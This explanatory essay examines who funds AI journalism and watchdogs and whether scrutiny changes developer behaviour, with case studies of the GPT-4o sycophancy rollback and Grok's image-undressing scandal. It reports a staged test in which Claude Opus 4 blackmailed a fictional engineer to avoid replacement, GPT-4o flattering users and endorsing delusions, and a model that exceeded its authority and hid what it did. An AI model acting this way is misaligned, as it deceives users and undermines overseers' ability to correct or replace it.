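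People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows answer to the host's editors. The journalist Kevin Roose, who also benefited from Tarbell's funding, said Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with the newsletter Platformer. Editor & Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* reports that Tarbell gave $480,000 to Roose's NPR podcast with Platformer's Casey Newton and $250,000 to another NPR team.

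Even if a firewall perfectly protects the content of stories, donors can still influence which ones get written, because they choose which jobs to fund. Tarbell's priorities for its new fund include reporting on frontier developers and on their influence over American politics. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, with more for senior fellows, and describes three months of training in AI and journalism before nine months in a newsroom. The training gives Tarbell another opportunity to shape what fellows consider important.

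Money like that matters to a struggling newsroom. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* points out that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. The public may well benefit from an extra reporter covering a powerful company, but donors have helped decide which company that reporter covers.

The Examiner tried to show that the money had affected coverage. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. Its examples included deepfakes, the energy use of data centres and chatbots that might encourage self-harm. But it published no counts, and it didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who write about the same things. It also discounted the fellows' positive stories because the same fellows often wrote negative ones, which must be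 true of almost any AI reporter.

Tani, who works at Semafor, knew of scoops by Tarbell fellows that were positive about AI and others that were critical of OpenAI and Anthropic. He still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view. Semafor had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing anything.

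Some evidence suggests that the fellows are good at the job. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the outside evaluator Apollo Research, wrote that the fellows who contacted him had read the relevant paper and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he dealt with. He wrote this while recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, so his praise also needs checking.

Tarbell also publishes its own outlet, Transformer, which has no host newsroom to provide a second firewall. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the primary funder and says funders have no editorial role.

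### Donors with other views

OpenAI also funds journalism. In 2023 it gave the American Journalism Project, which supports local non-profit newsrooms, $5 million and another $5 million in technology credits. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive who said such partnerships "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reported that the two companies funded a programme for city newspapers. Much of this money helps newsrooms use AI rather than investigate it. Any effect on scrutiny would be indirect, but an editor whose new tools depend on OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

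The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds reporting, gives its AI Accountability Fellows up to $25,000 each. Its 2026 announcement, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, accuses technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Tarbell's main donor, by contrast, takes the danger of extinction seriously. Rejecting every story whose funder has an opinion would therefore exclude work from both camps.

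A disclosure can also be incomplete. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, funded a Guardian series on how AI is changing work. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, complained that the Guardian's disclosure left out the sum. The Guardian answered that the series was fully independent of its funders. Both statements can be true, but the sum would help readers judge how much the Guardian depended on the grant.

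Another safeguard is to pool donations. Press Forward Chicago collected nearly $1 million from 12 donors for immigration reporting and divided it among 12 news organisations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism* (2026). Pooling makes it harder for any one donor to influence any one newsroom, but it would help much less if one donor supplied 89 per cent of the money or if all the donors agreed with one another.

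### Who funds the watchdogs

OpenAI's suspicion that Elon Musk might be behind some of its critics had some basis, since he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But in the institute's December 2025 grading of AI companies, its experts gave Musk's xAI a lower grade than OpenAI, which is hard to explain if he was paying for favourable treatment.

*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports that Ekō, one of the campaign groups OpenAI subpoenaed, had already told the company that it had campaigned against Musk and that more than 70 per cent of its funding came from small online donations. A competitor is unlikely to control a group funded by small donors, but the group still has an interest in conflict because supporters may give more readily when a campaign has a villain.

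### When critical coverage gets it wrong

Developers and their supporters accuse critical reporters of alarmism, of misunderstanding the technology, and of presenting contrived tests as ordinary behaviour.

The charge of alarmism is the hardest of these to settle because it often depends on a forecast. Brett Neely, who edits AI coverage at NPR, said in NPR's *For reporters covering AI* (2026) that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his team at NPR tried to separate hyperbole from what people should worry about. He also wanted more reporting on harms that are already happening. An editor can do both without knowing whether the gravest warnings are right.

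A misdescribed test is much easier to check. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and TechCrunch reported in its headline that the model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline. Many readers would have thought this happened when Anthropic's engineers tried to switch the model off.

In a staged scenario described in the system card, Anthropic told the model it was an assistant at a fictional company and instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic also gave it emails implying that a newer AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Even when the emails said the new AI shared its values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs.

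Anthropic invented the engineer and the affair, and designed the scenario so that Opus 4 could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84 per cent blackmail rate therefore applies only to one artificial situation and cannot be used to estimate how often Opus 4 would blackmail a customer.

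TechCrunch explained in its article that Anthropic had designed the test to make blackmail the model's last resort, so the fault was mainly in the headline. The result was also worth reporting, because it showed that the model would do serious harm under some conditions. In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study in which models from several other developers also resorted to blackmail, and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

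A contrived test can still have value. Researchers told NPR that evaluations are poor at predicting how models will behave in situations the tests didn't cover. That is a reason to avoid treating either a bad result as ordinary behaviour or a good result as proof of safety.

### Why a conflict of interest doesn't refute a claim

A critic with a conflict of interest is more likely to publish a false claim, but the claim can still be informative. To use invented numbers, suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a neutral critic would publish it 90 per cent of the time if true and 10 per cent of the time if false. Publication then raises the probability that it is true from 50 to 90 per cent. If a critic with a grudge would publish it just as often if true, but 30 per cent of the time if false, publication raises the probability to 75 per cent.

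A critic's motive matters less once there is other evidence. NPR takes money from Tarbell, whose main donor worries about AI risk, and it reported that outside evaluators weren't getting enough time to test models. But METR had said much the same about its evaluation of o3 in April 2025, well before Tarbell announced the grants, so the claim about time was sound in at least that case.

A critic's motives still matter for anything the reader can't check, especially what the critic left out. A funded reporter could write ten accurate stories about OpenAI and never look at Anthropic. Readers who checked each story would find nothing wrong, but would still come away with a distorted comparison of the two companies.

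The same standard must apply to developers, who have a larger financial interest in most release decisions than any of their critics do. An interest in the outcome doesn't by itself disprove a claim, whether the claim appears in an OpenAI system card or a donor-funded news report.

### Checks for a critical report

A reader can do most of these in a few minutes:

- Open the system card, court filing or study behind the main claim, and read the paragraphs around the quoted sentence or number.
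- Find out whether the behaviour occurred in a test or in ordinary use. If it was a test, look for the instructions the model received and the options it had.
- Check which version of the model the report describes, and whether the public can use that version.
- Ask how each source could know what the report attributes to them, particularly if the source is anonymous.
- Trace repeated claims to their origin, and count each origin only once.
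- Look up the outlet's licensing deals, lawsuits and grants. If the article has no disclosure, the donor's own list of grants may still name the outlet.
- See whether the developer's reply denies the facts or only attacks the critic. A reply that does neither may still add context that changes the story.
- Compare how the same critic treated a rival developer that did something similar.
- Return to the article after a few weeks, since an outlet may add a correction or disclosure without announcing it, as NBC did.

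## Does scrutiny change what developers do?

Developers sometimes reverse a decision soon after critics attack it. In June 2026, for example, a day after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic agreed to make the model's hidden safeguard visible. Such cases can make critics seem more influential than they are, because companies also have their own reasons for changing course and people easily forget criticism that achieves nothing.

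### How often developers respond

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied what happened after 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, using the 4,743 news reports attached to them. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that they consider responses. They count only official public replies from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. The reply must at least acknowledge the incident directly, and the organisation must offer it on its own initiative.

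Editors had tagged 163 reports covering 48 of the incidents, but the researchers found that only five of the reports met the definition. Many of the others described what victims, parents or legislators had done. Some contained comments that a journalist or regulator had requested from a company, and these often blamed somebody else. When a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer said that customers could tailor it to their own practice. Google's admission of the Gemini break-ins might not count as a response either, because the Wall Street Journal had asked about them first.

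The five genuine responses all promised improvement, but the researchers found nothing in them about what the organisations had learned or would do differently. One of the five came from Microsoft, whose chatbot Tay had posted racist messages within a day of its launch.

A single organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, so it was obvious whom to hold responsible. These cases made up only 33 per cent of the incidents with a tagged response. Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party doesn't make accountability more likely.

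That comparison is weaker than it looks, because in 29 per cent of the incidents with a tagged response, nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system, so someone else must have responded. One of these incidents, in which fake nude pictures of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, had 21 tagged responses. If we leave out the cases with no known developer or deployer, the two percentages become roughly 50 and 47. These figures don't show that an obvious culprit makes a response either more or less likely.

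Legal pressure may matter more. In seven of the incidents with responses, the product that harmed its users was built and deployed by the same organisation. In three, authorities held the organisation to account, sometimes under existing trading or data laws. In the other four, the responses were mostly minor, such as a statement or a temporarily disabled feature. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule.

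None of these figures measures how often developers respond to harm in general. The database misses most harms because it depends on news reports. The true rate could be higher, since a company may have compensated a victim privately or repaired a product without announcing it. But news outlets favour controversial incidents, and if companies are more willing to respond to those, the true rate could be lower.

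### Asking people about media influence

Another way to study influence is to ask the people involved. In *Beyond policy agenda-setting* (2018), Fawzi surveyed 338 people who worked on or reported on German energy policy, including members of parliament, officials, campaigners, researchers, public relations staff and journalists. Respondents believed that news coverage strongly influenced which issues reached the political agenda, and that it also had an effect when policies were being written, evaluated or ended. They saw only the implementation stage as less open to influence.

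If AI companies work similarly, journalists may influence which safety problems executives discuss and what rules they write, but have less effect on how engineers apply those rules. This is a guess, because companies don't have to answer to voters, and the survey measured people's beliefs about media influence, not the influence itself.

Van Aelst and Walgrave (2011) report in *Minimal or Massive* that almost two-thirds of the members of parliament they surveyed in four European countries agreed that the media decide which issues are important. But studies that compare coverage with what politicians do afterwards usually find a more modest effect. Of 19 such studies, eight found considerable influence, four some, and seven little or none.

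Van Aelst and Walgrave suggest several reasons for the difference. A politician may leak a story, and colleagues who have to react to it may then credit the journalist. Members of parliament with little influence may blame the media for their lack of influence. But studies of behaviour can miss real influence, because politicians avoid issues they expect the press to ignore.

Researchers can make the same mistakes when studying AI companies. Suppose an employee argues against a release for months and finally talks to a reporter. If executives then cancel the release, the press will seem to have changed their minds, although colleagues may already have persuaded them. Executives may also thank the public for its feedback after making a change that their lawyers insisted on. And if a developer drops a risky feature because it expects bad publicity, researchers will have no critical article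 or reversal to count.

### Statements, rules and products

Van Aelst and Walgrave also note that most studies with relatively strong effects looked at parliamentary debates or politicians' public communications, and fewer looked at policies with practical consequences. This is a reason to ask exactly what a developer changed after criticism.

A company changes its statement when it gives a new explanation, apologises or publishes a missing document, as Google did with its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It changes a rule when it alters what its staff or users may do, as Meta did by deleting passages from its chatbot standards. Governments can change rules too. A product changes only if it behaves differently in use.

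When a developer changes a product, outsiders can often test the change. A new internal rule is harder to verify, but it may matter more because it can apply to every later model. Statements are the easiest to change, and a company can apologise without altering anything else.

### GPT-4o, April and May 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update that made GPT-4o more flattering on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Some of its expert testers had already felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company launched the update anyway because the formal tests looked good and the few users who had tried it seemed to like it.

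Over the next two days, staff monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users, in a post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

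Many people had complained by then. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes concern among users, AI experts and former executives about a model that had supported even delusions and destructive ideas. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this".

Users' complaints are hard to separate from the company's own findings, because staff were monitoring user feedback as well as other evidence. The complaints probably had some effect, though. OpenAI's measurements before the launch had been favourable, and the company later suspected that training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped to make it too agreeable. Written complaints can include details that such ratings lack, such as that an answer encouraged a bad decision. But neither of OpenAI's accounts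 includes data from that weekend, and since some testers already had doubts, staff might have found the fault without any public outcry.

The press may have had less influence on the decision. On 30 April, two days after OpenAI began restoring the old version, Willison (2025) wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that he had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. Any stories they wrote came too late to affect the withdrawal, although earlier coverage may have added to the pressure. OpenAI doesn't mention a regulator in either of its accounts, and a regulator would have had very little time to act in four days.

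Willison also called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin". On 2 May the company published the longer account, and Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was delighted with it. His criticism may not have prompted the longer account, because Altman had promised on 29 April, before Willison's post, to "share more in the coming days".

OpenAI changed its rules as well as the product. It promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when its measurements looked good. It also said it would explain known limitations when it announced updates to ChatGPT. Anyone can check the second promise by reading the announcements. The first is harder to check because outsiders rarely hear about blocked launches. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is consistent with the first promise, since the model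 had failed to stay within its authority and to tell users what it had done. By then, though, the Hugging Face attack had given the company a much stronger reason to be careful.

### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, is available on his social network, X, and as a separate service. Just before Christmas 2025, it gained an "edit image" button that let users alter any picture on X. People soon complained that others were using it to undress women and children in real photographs, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, which relays an AFP report. The opinion article *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing research by the Center for Countering Digital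 Hate.

Most of the dates below come from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026).

- Early January: X's safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the statement, which put the responsibility on users.
- 5 January: Ofcom contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in Britain. X met the deadline, and xAI replied the same day.
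- 12 January: Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. It can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
- 14 January: X announced that it had restricted the editing of pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it was blocking some image generation by location, according to Newswav's *Elon Musk's X restricts Grok photo editing amid concerns*.
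- 15 January: Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation.

Shortly before the announcement, Musk was still saying that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" might sometimes make it do something unexpected (quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases*, 2026). Within days, the company had gone from warning users to changing the product.

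Regulators are the most likely immediate cause of the restrictions. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) says they followed "concerns among global regulators". X blocked some functions only in places where the images were illegal, which is better evidence than the timing because it suggests that X was considering legal risk. But the editing restriction applied to all Grok users, so local law doesn't fully explain the restrictions.

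Journalists and complainants may still have caused the change indirectly. Ofcom says it contacted X after "deeply concerning reports", and without those reports it might have acted later or not at all. It was also about to become illegal in Britain, from 6 February, to create such images or ask for them. xAI doesn't appear to have published anything comparable to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, so outsiders can't tell what its staff had discovered for themselves or when.

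### What changed after the Grok announcement

The new restrictions only partly worked. On the morning of 15 January, according to reports cited by Taylor Wessing, people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear. The Media Leader noted that The Verge had found it easy to get Grok to undress women, and that users had evaded earlier filters by replacing blocked words with harmless ones. In October, CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported that Reuters had also found Grok still producing sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented.

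X also limited image generation to paying subscribers, according to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*. The company said its measures would help hold people accountable for abusing Grok. That may be true, since a payment makes a user easier to identify, but X could also earn money from the restriction.

Ofcom had less power over the separate Grok service. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that British law doesn't generally cover images a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images there. Yet in October it reported that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had blocked images of real people in revealing clothing on that service too, after discussions with the regulator.

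If Ofcom's account is right, a regulator can influence a developer even where it has no formal power to act. But Ofcom benefits from taking credit, and it wasn't the only authority involved. The European Commission had opened an investigation on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator opened one on 3 February.

While gathering evidence, Ofcom also discovered that accounts without a verified adult age could still see some pornography on X. It raised the problem, and X changed the service. Publicity is a less likely explanation for this change than for the image-editing limits, because Ofcom found the fault itself. X made the change before Ofcom had decided whether the company had broken the law, and Ofcom still hadn't decided by October.

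The scandal also led to a rule for other developers. According to the AFP report, EU governments and the European Parliament used a revision of the AI Act to ban systems that digitally undress people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed more rules or better enforcement of existing ones. Only if it is enforced can the ban reach developers that the press has never written about.

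### When developers resist

A company can also use its reply to defend the original decision. Richards and colleagues cite Microsoft's post about Tay, which acknowledged that the release had failed but still called Twitter "the logical place" to test the chatbot on a massive group of users.

In 2025 OpenAI went further and subpoenaed non-profit critics. The groups called the subpoenas intimidation, while OpenAI said they were part of its legal dispute with Musk. One way to judge the company's motive would be to check across all the subpoenas whether critics with no apparent connection to Musk received demands as broad as those sent to critics with one.

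Even a justified subpoena can take up a small organisation's time and leave it with legal fees. The Midas Project, which received one, still accused OpenAI twice in 2026 of breaking California law, so the subpoena evidently didn't silence it. The subpoenas also gave reporters a new story about OpenAI. It would be much harder to find a group that quietly dropped a campaign because of the subpoenas, or a former employee who decided not to contact a watchdog.

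### How to tell whether scrutiny was the cause

A reversal that follows criticism is weak evidence that the criticism caused it, because critics object to so many releases. Suppose critics object to 90 of a company's 100 releases, and the company later changes ten of the 100 for unrelated reasons. About nine of those ten changes will follow criticism. Someone who studied only the reversals would overestimate the critics' influence.

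"Caused" can also mean different things. *One concept, many interpretations*, a paper on the media and politics, distinguishes news coverage that is necessary for a political initiative from coverage that makes one easier and coverage that has no effect. Complaints about GPT-4o may well have sped up a withdrawal that would have happened anyway. Reports about Grok may have been necessary for Ofcom to act as early as 5 January, but that isn't certain.

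Dated internal records would be the best evidence in a single case. Messages from the weekend of 26 and 27 April 2025, for example, could show whether OpenAI's staff first learned of the flattery from public posts or from their own monitoring, and what the company planned to do before the complaints spread. Public statements are weaker evidence, since a company that feared a fine may prefer to say it listened to users.

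Critics are also a more plausible cause of a change when the company does exactly what they asked and nothing more. Anthropic made the Fable 5 safeguard visible but kept the restriction, which fits a response to the complaint about secrecy better than a general loss of confidence in the safeguard.

Researchers could learn more about the effects of scrutiny in general by comparing cases. They could look for two developers whose models had similar faults, only one of which received much coverage, and see which developer fixed the fault first. But worse faults tend to get more coverage, and companies have more reason to fix them anyway. A better comparison would be between faults whose coverage was affected by chance, such as one that became known on the day of an election and another in a quiet news week.

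Whatever the method, the researcher would need to list the criticisms before checking what happened to the products, so that the list includes those that developers ignored. Testing the products again some months later would also help, because a restriction that disappears once reporters lose interest would suggest that their attention had kept it in place.

### Might developers disclose less?

Scrutiny could also make developers more secretive. Critics learned about the hidden Fable 5 safeguard from a paragraph in Anthropic's system card, and they caught xAI breaking its honesty limit because the company had published both the limit and the score. Each developer could have avoided the criticism, at least for a while, by publishing less.

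There is little evidence so far that scrutiny has made developers disclose less. The average score in Stanford's transparency index did fall in 2025, but that may be due to competition rather than fear of critics, since rivals can learn from what a company publishes. Some developers have also moved towards disclosing more. OpenAI promised fuller explanations after the GPT-4o update, and system cards have grown longer, although a long card can still leave out the most awkward result.

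Researchers could test this by checking whether a developer's next system card still includes the kinds of information that brought it bad publicity in the last one. Some items will disappear for ordinary reasons, so the researchers would have to compare the criticised items with ones that nobody had criticised. If the criticised items disappeared more often, scrutiny would be a likely cause.

A legal duty to publish can limit the damage if it specifies what companies must disclose. Critics can also encourage disclosure by being more lenient about faults that a developer reports than about faults it conceals. When OpenAI announced that it had misconfigured a health test and corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores, readers got better information. If critics had treated the correction as a scandal, the next developer to find such a mistake would have had a reason to keep quiet.
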